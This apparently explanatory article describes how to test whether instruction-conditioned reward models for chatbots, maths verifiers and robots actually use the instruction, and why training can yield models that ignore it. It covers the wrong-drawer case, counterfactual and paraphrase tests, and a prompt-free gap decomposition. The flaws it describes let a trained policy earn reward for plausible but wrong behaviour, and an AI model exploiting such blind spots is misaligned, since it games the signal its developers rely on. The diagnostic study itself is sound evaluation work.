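# Testing whether instruction-conditioned reward models actually use the instruction

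## What does it mean for a reward model to use the instruction?

An instruction-conditioned reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how well a behaviour fulfils an instruction. The instruction is text that states the goal, such as a command to a robot, a user's prompt to a chatbot or a maths question. The behaviour is what the model scores, such as a video of the robot, a written response or a worked solution. Developers use the scores to train other AI systems, choose between their outputs and measure the quality of those outputs. They do this mostly because checking everything by hand costs too much and few real goals can be written as a formula.

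The score should depend on both the instruction and the behaviour. In practice it can depend mainly on the behaviour, so that smooth, competent-looking work scores highly even when the instruction was for something else.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) represents a reward model as a function r: X × Y → ℝ, which takes an instruction x and a behaviour y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, or a vision-language model (one that also accepts images), to output scores. A judge does a similar job without the extra training. It is a general model prompted to score a behaviour or pick the better of two.

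A verifier is a reward model that estimates whether a solution, or a step of it, is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two designs. An outcome reward model learns only from labels on the final answer and estimates, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how likely that answer is to be correct. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step.

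The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model, called the policy, writes responses, and an optimiser adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, drawing N responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, lists further uses in robotics, including selecting training data, ranking candidate actions and detecting failures while the robot is still moving.

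A score that ignores the instruction harms some of these uses more than others. In best-of-N sampling, every candidate answers the same prompt, so a score for general quality may still pick a decent response, provided most candidates are on topic. Such a score is not enough for a developer who trains one robot on many tasks with a single reward model, or who searches an archive for videos of a particular task.

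For chat models the usual training data are preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer then fits the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

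Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both leaves the probability unchanged. Both responses also share one instruction, so the formula never compares the same behaviour under two instructions. This is partly why a trained model can end up not using the instruction.

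### An early version in a grid world

Learning a reward for many instructions predates current chatbots. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) wanted to train agents to follow commands without programming a separate test of success for each one. Their agent moved coloured blocks around a small grid under instructions such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square. They trained a reward model alongside the agent to estimate the probability that a state of the grid satisfied an instruction. The agent received a reward whenever that probability exceeded one half.

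The positive examples were instructions paired with expert goal states, which were pictures of the finished arrangement without the steps that led to it. The negative examples were states the agent had reached, paired with the instruction it was following at the time. As the agent improved, more and more of these negatives were actually successes. In the best runs, the researchers used a crude but effective fix, discarding the three quarters of the negatives that the reward model scored highest.

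The researchers had also programmed the true reward for this task, so they could check the learned reward against it. Agreement peaked at 99.5 per cent. When they held out a tenth of the 990 instructions during training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. No agent could learn to carry out hundreds of different commands from a reward that ignored them, so the reward model must have used the instruction. The conditions were favourable, however. The commands came from a simple formal grammar, and the best performance took more than 100,000 examples.

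Bahdanau and colleagues write Γ(c) for the set of states that satisfy an instruction c. The notation extends to whole behaviours, so Γ(x) below means the set of behaviours that fulfil instruction x.

### How a model scores a robot video

A vision-language model that scores a robot video takes frames and the text of the instruction as input, and its output can take several forms. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model of the same name to estimate, at each frame, the task's progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given a second video, the model also predicts which of the two better completes the task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of score in simulation: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five grades. Policies learned faster from either kind of learned progress score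 than from a learned success score, and the team chose the five grades because people find them easier to annotate consistently. Their rubric grades the final state. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the command has changed, a 2 that there is a small but insufficient change, a 3 that there is good progress with one or more major requirements unmet, a 4 that one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 that everything is as the command required. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) contrasts two other ways to get a score from a model. Generative Value Learning has the model output progress values directly, while TOPReward takes the probability that the model assigns to a token signalling completion.

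### The wrong drawer

Suppose a person tells a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the robot opens the upper one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to study what happens when a robot trains on a flawed reward. It calls this mistake a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. Under Lee and colleagues' rubric, a video of this attempt should get a 1 because the middle drawer is still shut.

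Much of the video still looks right, because the arm moves to a handle, grips it and pulls a drawer open. Most failed attempts look nothing like that. A reward model that has learned what opening a drawer looks like, but little about which drawer the command names, will score this video close to the successes. Generic plausibility is the credit a reward model gives a behaviour for resembling competent work on some instruction of the same general kind.

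The equivalent in chat is a good answer to a different question. A user might ask for the case against a congestion charge and receive a well-organised, courteous and accurate case for one. Its structure, tone and concrete examples would deserve credit if the user had asked the opposite question, and a score based on those features would be the same for both prompts. Some of that credit is legitimate because people do prefer clear writing, but the score is faulty if it reflects little else.

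In mathematics, a solution is generically plausible if it is internally coherent. For example, a problem might ask for the price of twelve tickets at £8 each with a 10 per cent discount. A solution that multiplies 12 by 8 and stops at £96 contains no false step. It would be correct if there were no discount, but the answer to this problem is £86.40. A verifier that checks only whether each line follows from the last would pass it.

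Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores of the reward models they studied, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them considerably. Deletion is not a decisive test, because a worked solution often restates enough of the problem for a model to reconstruct it. Still, it is hard to say that a model checks solutions against the question if it scores them much the same without it.

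### Sensitivity and grounding

"Using the instruction" covers two properties that are easily confused. Both concern a counterfactual instruction x′, which is a changed instruction that a tester pairs with the same behaviour y and chooses so that the correct score is known to change.

- **Instruction sensitivity** means that the score changes when the instruction changes, in whatever direction: r(x, y) ≠ r(x′, y).
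- **Instruction grounding** means that the score changes in the right direction. If y fulfils x and does not fulfil x′, then r(x, y) > r(x′, y).

Sensitivity is necessary for grounding but not sufficient, as the drawer task shows. Luo and colleagues took 3,584 simulated attempts at this task and had Robometer rescore the same frames under other instructions. The numbers below are Robometer's mean estimates of the probability of success.

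| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's score clearly depends on the instruction, but it reflects the kind of task requested and not which drawer the robot was told to open. For a video of the robot opening the middle drawer, changing the instruction to ask for a cup lowers the score from 0.679 to almost zero, as it should. Changing it to ask for the top drawer should also lower the score, but raises it to 0.747. Videos of the robot opening the top drawer score slightly lower with the top-drawer instruction than with the middle-drawer one.

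The top drawer was partly open at the start of every attempt, which might explain why a video of the middle drawer earned some credit under the command to open the top one. But it doesn't explain why naming the bottom drawer raised the score further. RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two models that Lee and colleagues trained, showed the same pattern as Robometer. Under the command to open the top drawer, it gave middle-drawer videos 4.91 out of 5 and top-drawer videos 4.83.

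The first row of the table shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. Under the original command, the model ranks the videos in the right order by a narrow margin, so someone who tested only that command would find nothing wrong. A tester who tried only the instruction about the cup would conclude that the model follows instructions well. The fault appears when the new instruction keeps the same task but changes the object.

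Liu and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort the errors of robot reward models. Some models show "instruction insensitivity", giving one video identical scores under instructions with different goals. Others show "responsive but semantically incorrect grounding", where the score changes with the instruction but is often higher for the wrong goal. These errors call for different diagnoses, because in the first the text has little effect on the score, while in the second the model has failed to connect some part of the text, frequently the name of an object, with what is in the picture. An average accuracy can hide which error a model makes.

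A reward model trained purely on Bradley-Terry comparisons can add a different constant to its scores for each instruction without changing the training loss, because each comparison stays within one instruction. If a behaviour's score changes when the instruction changes, the change may therefore reflect only that constant. Comparing two behaviours under the same instruction cancels it. The constant can't explain the result in the table, because under "open the top drawer" the middle-drawer videos outscore the top-drawer ones within a single row.

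### When the score should stay still

A reward model can be too sensitive to the instruction. "Open the middle drawer" and "pull out the drawer in the middle" have the same goal, so a score that changes much between them is responding to wording. Two instructions are paraphrases when their goal sets are equal, Γ(x) = Γ(x′), and a good reward model gives any behaviour the same score under both. Exact equality is unrealistic for a neural network, but rewording should change the score far less than changing the goal does. Lee and colleagues relied on the same principle when preparing their data. They corrected misspelt commands such as "palce dishes in the dish rack" with a rewriting step designed to preserve the meaning, and kept the videos and their scores.

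A change of goal should not always lower the score. A video of the middle drawer opening fulfils both "open the middle drawer" and "open any drawer", so changing the instruction from the first to the second is no reason to lower its score. The same change should raise the score of the upper-drawer video from failure to success. The correct score depends on whether the behaviour is in the new goal set, and a test that only rewards large changes in score would get both cases wrong.

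A robot can partly fulfil an instruction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a video in which a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video would merit partial credit if the command had been to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did at least move the pepper, but no credit if the command had been to clean the pot.

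## How is a counterfactual-instruction test built and scored?

Counterfactual-instruction tests differ mainly in how close the new instruction is to the original. An instruction unrelated to the behaviour is easy to find, but a model can pass that test with very little understanding. Changing a single requirement takes more care, but it reveals more about whether the model uses the instruction.

### From deleting the instruction to reversing a preference

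The crudest change is to delete the instruction and score the behaviour alone. If the score barely changes, the instruction probably contributed little to it, unless the response restates enough of the question to compensate. If the score changes more, the reason is unclear. Reward models are rarely trained on blank instructions, so the score may change just because the input is unusual. There is also no right answer to compare the score with, since there is no instruction for the behaviour to fulfil or fail. Deletion can suggest that a model neglects the instruction, but it can't establish grounding.

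The original instruction can be replaced with a generic one instead of being left blank. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied reward models that developers use to pick training data, and rescored responses under "Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt. Almost any response fulfils the two generic instructions, so a model that keeps the score high has not made a mistake. The substitution is more useful for estimating the prompt-free reward, which is the part of a score that depends on the response alone. When every response in a dataset has the same instruction, any differences in score come from the responses. The estimate is rough because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge, a generic prompt, like an empty one, may be unlike the inputs the model was built for.

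Shuffling the instructions across a dataset pairs each behaviour with an instruction meant for another. The mismatched pair should usually score lower, since a recipe for lentil soup does not answer a question about tenancy law. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew four random prompts for each response and counted how often the response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four. Passing is weak evidence of grounding, because a model can pass by detecting only that the prompt and the response share a topic.

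One harder version of the test used random prompts within 10 per cent of the original's length, and another used the four most similar prompts in the dataset, measured by shared words or by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). But a very similar prompt may ask for the same thing, in which case the score should not fall. Random shuffling has the same problem when a dataset covers few tasks. With 20 equally common robot tasks, about one in 20 shuffled videos gets an instruction for the task it already shows.

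A cross-task instruction avoids such accidents because the tester takes it from a task known to be different, such as picking up a cup when the video shows a drawer opening. A model that fails this test has a serious fault, but one that passes may still be unable to tell one drawer from another, as Robometer's scores in the previous section showed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a more demanding test for chat by having a language model write, for each original prompt, three related prompts that asked for something else.

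A minimal-edit instruction changes one element and leaves the rest alone. Liu and colleagues wrote four for each task they tested this way, changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. The edits for one task, hanging all three mugs on a mug rack, are as follows.

| Element changed | Original requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Mugs | Plates |
| Action | Hang on the rack | Stand upright on the table |
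| Placement | Hang on the rack | Place beside the rack |
| Constraint | All three | Exactly two, with one on the table |

The video shows a robot hanging three mugs, so all four edited instructions should score lower than the original. The pattern of failures also helps diagnose the model. If the score drops when the action is changed but not when the object is changed, the model is probably using the verb but not the noun.

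All the designs so far compare one behaviour under several instructions, but a developer training a policy needs to compare several behaviours under one instruction. A preference reversal makes both comparisons, using two behaviours and two instructions that call for opposite rankings. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built such a test for chat in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the better essay is the one with verified nutritional facts and historical data, and under the other, it is the one that considers the economic impact on the food industry.

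A model that ignores the criterion ranks the two essays the same way both times, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right, however well it judges general quality. Pitis and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dataset in which the preference under the stated context mostly agreed with the preference without it, so a model could score well while making little use of the context. Reversals are harder to build because each item needs two responses that win under different instructions. To keep the right answers clear, the team accepted that items would be fairly easy for a model that did use the criterion.

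### Paraphrases as a control

Rewording alone can change a score, so a tester needs paraphrases as well as counterfactuals. If an edited instruction lowers a score by 0.05, that is little evidence that the model responded to the change in meaning when paraphrases of the original move the score by as much in either direction.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used three paraphrases of each prompt and reported both the average shift and the average size of the shift. Both are needed because shifts of +0.05 and −0.05 average to zero even though the score is unstable. Liu and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark, RoboRMBench, that applies the same control to videos.

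Paraphrases can also be faulty. The language model that wrote them for Modrzejewski and Radzikowski produced no valid paraphrase for 50 of 519 prompts. Those prompts had a median length of 113 words, against 40 for the others, so the control provides less evidence about long prompts. A second model judged that 90 per cent of the accepted paraphrases preserved the task. Excluding the rest barely changed the average shift, but inaccurate paraphrases could make a good reward model look unstable.

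### Counting wins, ties and chance

Liu and colleagues score their robot tests with a measure called task grounding accuracy. For each successful episode e, they compare frames from the first and last 2 per cent of the video and take the model's average gain in score between them. Write Δₑ(x) for that gain under instruction x. If x is the true instruction, N the set of negative instructions and E⁺ the set of successful episodes, then

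$$\mathrm{TGA} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} \mathbf{1}\Big[\Delta_e(x) > \max_{x' \in N}\Delta_e(x')\Big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of successful episodes in which the true instruction earns a larger gain than every negative instruction. For example, a video might gain 0.62 under the true instruction and 0.20, 0.35, 0.58 and 0.64 under four negative ones. The true instruction beats three of the four, but the episode scores 0 because the fourth has a larger gain.

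Liu and colleagues compute the measure separately for cross-task and minimal-edit instructions. Using only successful episodes guarantees that the true instruction is the right answer. But it also excludes failed attempts, such as opening the wrong drawer, where misreading the instruction could do the most harm in training.

The chance level depends on the size of the set N. If N contains k instructions and a scorer gives random numbers, the true instruction has a 1/(k + 1) probability of scoring highest. That is 20 per cent with four edits and 25 per cent with three related tasks. As a check, Liu and colleagues ran a random scorer, which got 21.45 per cent on the four edits and 9.85 per cent on the cross-task version. The second figure is about what nine negatives would give. An accuracy of 30 per cent is therefore better than chance in both versions, but by different amounts.

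A model can do respectably on every type of edit and still have low overall accuracy, because overall accuracy counts only the episodes in which it beats all the edits. A model that beats each of four edits in 80 per cent of episodes could beat all four in as many as 80 per cent, if its errors all fall on the same episodes, or as few as 20 per cent, if no two errors fall on the same episode. If the errors were independent, it would beat all four in 41 per cent.

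The formula requires a strict win, so a tie counts as a failure. If ties counted as successes, a model that gave every video the same score under every instruction would get 100 per cent instead of zero. The strict rule does not distinguish an insensitive model, which ties, from a badly grounded one, which loses, so Liu and colleagues report the rate of ties separately for each type of edit.

### Two drawers and two instructions

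The difference between comparing instructions and comparing behaviours is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose video M shows a robot opening the middle drawer and video U shows it opening the upper one. A reward model gives these invented scores:

| Instruction | Video M | Video U |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Open the upper drawer | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Video M, which shows the middle drawer being opened, scores 0.80 under "open the middle drawer" and 0.75 under "open the upper drawer". Video U, which shows the upper drawer being opened, scores 0.70 and 0.72 under the same two instructions. The model would pass a minimal-edit test on both videos because each scores higher under its own instruction. But under "open the upper drawer", M still scores higher than U, 0.75 to 0.72, so a robot training on that command would get more reward for opening the wrong drawer.

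The instruction has some effect on the model's scores, since M's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03 when the command changes. The effect is too small to overcome a general bias toward M, which might come from something as irrelevant as a smoother movement or a clearer camera view.

### The constant that training leaves free

Comparing one video's scores under two instructions has a further weakness if the model learned from Bradley-Terry comparisons. As the previous section noted, such training leaves a constant free for each instruction. Call that constant c(x), and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The constant cancels between two behaviours under the same instruction, but not for one behaviour under two instructions:

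$$r'(x_1,y) - r'(x_2,y) = r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) + c(x_1) - c(x_2)$$

If the drawer scores came from a Bradley-Terry model, adding 0.10 to both scores under "open the upper drawer" would not change the training loss. But M would then fail the minimal-edit test, because it would get 0.85 under the wrong command and 0.80 under the right one. Subtracting 0.10 instead would make U fail, because it would get 0.62 under the right command and 0.70 under the wrong one. All three versions of the model would give the highest score to the same video under any given command, but their test results would differ.

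Such offsets occur in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for them by giving every prompt the same reply, a polite promise to help that answered nothing. They then compared the reply's score under each original prompt with its scores under three related tasks. With no offset, the original prompt should score highest about a quarter of the time. This happened with five models, but with two others the original scored highest 43 and 47 per cent of the time. With the real responses, it scored highest between 94 and 97 per cent of the time for those two models, so most of their success did depend on the response.

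Training on ratings should limit these offsets, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt moves the scores away from the ratings people gave. Offsets may still appear on new prompts, however. The model with the 43 per cent result was trained on ratings.

### Removing both offsets

With two behaviours and two instructions, a tester can remove the constant altogether. Let y₁ be the behaviour that fulfils x₁ and y₂ the one that fulfils x₂. The interaction is

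$$I = r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2)$$

This works because each score can be written as a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y), where a is an offset for the instruction, b is an offset for the behaviour and m is the part that depends on the pairing. Each a and each b appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the m terms remain. This removes any general preference for one video, along with any constant that training left free.

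In the drawer example, I = 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.75 + 0.72 = 0.07. Adding 0.10 to both scores in the second row gives 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.85 + 0.82, which is also 0.07. The positive value means that the correct pairings score higher once both offsets are removed.

The interaction I can be positive even when the ranking does not reverse correctly. Let D be M's average lead over U across the two instructions, here (0.10 + 0.03)/2 = 0.065. M's lead is D + I/2 under its own instruction and D − I/2 under the other. The ranking reverses correctly only if I is greater than twice the size of D, which is 0.13 here, and I is only 0.07. A tester who reports only the interaction could credit the model with some grounding and miss that it would still score the wrong drawer higher under the other instruction.

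The real scores from Luo and colleagues are worse than the invented ones. For the middle and top drawers, Robometer's mean scores give 0.679 − 0.619 − 0.747 + 0.602 = −0.085. The wrong pairings score higher in total even after both offsets cancel, so a general tendency to score middle-drawer videos higher cannot explain the result.

Task grounding accuracy has some of the same protection. For most of the models Liu and colleagues tested, the gain is the score at the end of the video minus the score at the start, both under the same instruction, so any constant the instruction adds cancels out. Comparing the gains under two instructions is therefore equivalent to computing an interaction, with the opening frames as the second behaviour. But subtraction doesn't cancel an effect that multiplies the score. For example, RynnValue, one of the models in the benchmark, estimates the seconds left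 until the task is complete, so it could show a larger gain under an instruction that describes a longer job, even when the video is the same.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose y₁ and y₂ get success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 under x₁, and 0.60 and 0.50 under x₂. The interaction is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01. After conversion to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), it becomes about +1.99. A transformation that preserves the order of the scores can't change which behaviour wins under each instruction, so a preference reversal is the safer test when scores cluster near the top of their range. For a model trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons, the interaction should use the raw scores, because the free constant is simply added to them.

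### Ways to build a bad test

The most damaging error is to choose a new instruction that the original behaviour also fulfils. A robot that hangs three mugs has, on an ordinary reading, also hung two. If the edited instruction were just "hang two mugs", a high score would be correct, but the test would count it as a failure. Liu and colleagues avoid this by asking for exactly two, with the third on the table. The same error can occur with open-ended prompts. A sonnet about the sea is also a poem about the sea, so removing the sonnet requirement from the prompt should not lower its score.

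Clumsy edits cause the opposite error, letting a poor model pass. Automatic word replacement can turn "open the middle drawer" into "open the cup drawer" or something less grammatical. A model may then give a lower score because the sentence is strange, without comparing it with the video. Grammatical but implausible instructions, such as hanging plates on a mug rack, may have a similar effect. A preference reversal guards against this because each instruction correctly describes one of the behaviours. Any general penalty for odd wording then lowers both behaviours' scores equally and cannot change their ranking.

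Negatives can be too easy even when they change only one word. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the robot throws four bottles into a dustbin, and the object edit replaces the bottles with books in the instruction. The standard scene contains no books, so a model could reject the edited instruction by detecting their absence, without identifying what the robot picked up. Their table-tidying task has a harder edit, which swaps the destinations of a figurine and a computer mouse. Both objects are on the table, so the model has to determine which one went where. The drawer test is also hard because every drawer named in the commands is in the picture.

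Technical mistakes can also make a model seem to ignore the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end-of-text marker from the input. For four of the five main models that use one, this shrank the gap between scores under the original prompt and scores under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations of the original scores. Someone who formatted the input wrongly could therefore blame the reward model. Checking first that the model reproduces its published benchmark scores, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, makes this less likely.

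A coarse rating scale produces ties. RoboReward has only five grades, so a small loss of confidence under an edited instruction may leave the grade unchanged. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the smaller of RoboReward's two versions tied in more than half of its comparisons for every type of edit. These ties may reflect real insensitivity to the instruction, the coarse scale, or both.

If the model's probabilities are available, a tester can replace the single grade with an expected grade. A model that puts 90 per cent on a 5 and 10 per cent on a 4 has an expected grade of 4.9. If a new instruction changes the split to 60 and 40, the expected grade falls to 4.6, although the most likely grade is still 5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored their open-weight judges this way. For one judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most likely grade was 5 for 77 per cent of responses in one dataset, so using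 the single grade would have been a very poor way to distinguish between most of those responses.

For two commercial judges, each rating was instead the average of ten samples, and 27 and 36 per cent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied. Random variation in the samples also breaks some ties in favour of the true instruction, so an insensitive judge that would score zero under the strict rule can rise towards the chance level. The baseline for comparison is therefore chance rather than zero.

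## Why can training produce a reward model that ignores the instruction?

A reward model trained on preferences usually sees each pair of behaviours under a single instruction. It can therefore reach a low loss by learning which behaviours tend to be preferred, whatever the instruction was. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for chat models, tests it on a published reward model and proposes a change to training.

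### One prompt for each pair of responses

Let Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be the gap between the scores of the chosen response y₁ and the rejected response y₂. Widening the gap lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, regardless of which feature of the text widened it.

Mao and colleagues point out that there are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so different samples typically contain different pairs. If each response appears with only one prompt, then for any reward model r(x, y), a function s(y) can give the same scores on the training set without seeing the prompts, by assigning each response the score that r gave it with its own prompt. The two have identical training losses, so the loss does not favor the one that uses the prompt.

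This would change if the same responses appeared under many questions. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the two responses to many questions, and each is right half the time. A scorer that ignores the question does best by giving both the same score, for a loss of 0.693 per question. A scorer that uses the question could score the right response 2 points higher each time, for a loss of 0.127. But paragraph-long chat answers rarely appear word for word under more than one prompt.

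Although s exists, training may not find it. A list of memorised scores is useless on new responses, so a prompt-free scorer that works on new pairs has to rely on features that carry over, such as length, formatting and tone. These often predict what annotators chose, and they are easier to detect than whether an answer fits its question. However, most reward models start as language models, which have already learned a good deal about how questions and answers fit together. Training therefore allows a model to neglect the prompt, but we can't infer from this argument how much it will.

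Learning the easy features first also weakens the training signal for the rest. The signal from one pair is proportional to 1 − σ(Δr), which is 0.5 when the reward gap Δr is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. Once length and tone produce a gap of 4, the model learns little from that pair about what the prompt asked for.

Learning from ordinary preference pairs may not require much matching of responses to instructions. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. On 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, maths and safety, the chosen response gave the better reconstruction about half the time, no better than chance. One explanation is that both responses are usually on topic and annotators choose between them on other grounds.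 The decoder may also miss finer points, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

Bradley-Terry training lets a reward model add any constant to all the scores for a prompt. Training on ratings addresses that problem, but it doesn't stop the model from ignoring the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models on ratings from 0 to 4, with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained with the averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the other model's selections from a pool covering many prompts. But each response in such data has only one prompt, so a model could still fit the ratings while ignoring the prompts.

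### Robot demonstrations and their matching commands

Robot data can make it even easier for a reward model to ignore the instruction. A demonstration is a recording of a task done properly, often by a person steering the robot, and the dataset pairs it with the instruction for that task. A dataset made up only of demonstrations therefore contains almost no failures and no mismatched instructions. If the reward model is trained to predict progress that rises from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last, it can do well by learning what the start, middle and end of a manipulation look like. For example, an arm that has released an object and pulled back is usually near the end of the task, whatever the instruction was.

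Adding failed attempts solves only part of the problem. If most of the failures are missed grasps and dropped objects, the model can separate them from successes by recognising clumsy movements. To learn to use the word "middle", it needs examples such as a smooth video of the upper drawer opening, labelled as a failure to open the middle one. Such examples are scarce unless developers create them, for instance by pairing videos with the wrong commands.

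In the grid world of Bahdanau and colleagues, by contrast, a state that failed one instruction could easily be the goal of another, so a model that ignored the instruction could not have fitted both labels.

### What happened when the prompts were swapped

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, on two of its training datasets. They measured the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the original prompt, then replaced that prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

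Suppose a reward model scores one lentil soup recipe 2 points higher than another when the prompt asks for lentil soup. If we replace the prompt with a question about tenancy law, neither recipe is useful, so most of the gap should disappear. If the gap stays near 2, most of it came from the recipes themselves. The free constant can't explain this result, because both responses share a prompt and the constant cancels out of the gap.

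This result shows that the prompt has little effect on the gap. It does not show that the model would choose wrongly when a sensible prompt called for the other response, because a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant and leaves no clear correct ranking. QRM-Llama3-8B had also trained on these datasets and may have partly memorised which responses won, so the gaps might depend more on the prompt when the responses are new.

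### Dividing the gap in two

Mao and colleagues split each gap Δr(x, y₁, y₂) under prompt x into a prompt-free gap d, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related gap, Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − d.

Mao and colleagues reject the obvious way to find d, which is to average each response's score over many prompts and subtract, because scores under different prompts may not share a scale. In their example, one response scores a million under one prompt in a thousand and zero under the rest. The other scores zero under those prompts and 1 under the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response scores higher under 99.9 per cent of prompts.

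They work with preference probabilities instead and set two requirements using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The prompt-related preference must reveal nothing about the model's overall preference between the two responses. The prompt-free preference must contain nothing beyond that overall preference. These requirements alone would allow a useless solution, in which one part is infinitely large for every pair and the other cancels it, because a preference that never varies carries no information. To rule this out, they also make the prompt-related preference as uncertain as possible across the dataset. They prove that the best solution satisfies

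$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - d\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

Once d is subtracted, the model should favour neither response on average over the prompts. The following example uses four equally likely prompts and d = 1.

| Prompt | Gap | Gap minus 1 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |

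The last column averages 0.5, so the prompt-free gap is 1. Half of the gap of 2 under prompt A comes from the responses alone. Under prompt D, the prompt-related gap of −1 cancels the prompt-free gap and leaves a tie.

Here d equals the ordinary average because the gaps are symmetrical around 1. If the gap under prompt A were 10 instead of 2, the average would rise to 3, but d would rise only to about 1.4, because the sigmoid limits the effect of any one extreme score.

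A binary search finds d. The left side of the equation falls as d rises, so the equation has only one solution. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, d must lie between −10 and 10, and the search starts at the midpoint, zero. The average there is 0.71, above one half, so d must be greater than zero. The next midpoint is 5, where the average is 0.02, so d must be less than 5. Eleven halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. The method needs no second reward model, but the existing one has to score each pair under many prompts.

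The prompt-free gap, d, depends on the weight given to each prompt as well as on the reward model. The equation weights prompts by how likely they are to have produced the two responses. Developers can calculate this if they have access to the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. In the example, if prompt A is the original and has a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others, d rises from 1 to about 1.63. If p is 1, d is 2 and the entire gap counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model used the prompt to score the responses.

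With two equally likely prompts, d is always the average of the two gaps, so it is the same quantity as D, the average lead of video M in the previous section's drawer example.

### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

A Bradley-Terry update increases the total gap but does not control which part of it grows. Mao and colleagues therefore choose the pairs for each update by their prompt-free gap (chosen minus rejected). They train on pairs where this gap is small or negative and return the others to the dataset, where each can be reconsidered a limited number of times. They set the cut-off by splitting recent gaps into two clusters and keeping a moving average of the boundary between them.

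A negative prompt-free gap means that the model's general preference conflicts with the annotator's choice. For example, the annotator may have chosen a short answer although the model tends to favour long ones. Training on that pair must either weaken the bias or strengthen the part of the score that depends on the prompt, and both are useful. Training on a pair with a large positive gap might only reinforce the bias.

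The team first tested the rule on data they had deliberately biased towards length. They selected pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, so that the chosen response was longer in 80 per cent of them, and trained a model with 1 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, the model quickly learned to favour longer responses. The team measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The new rule raised the model's average accuracy from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent.

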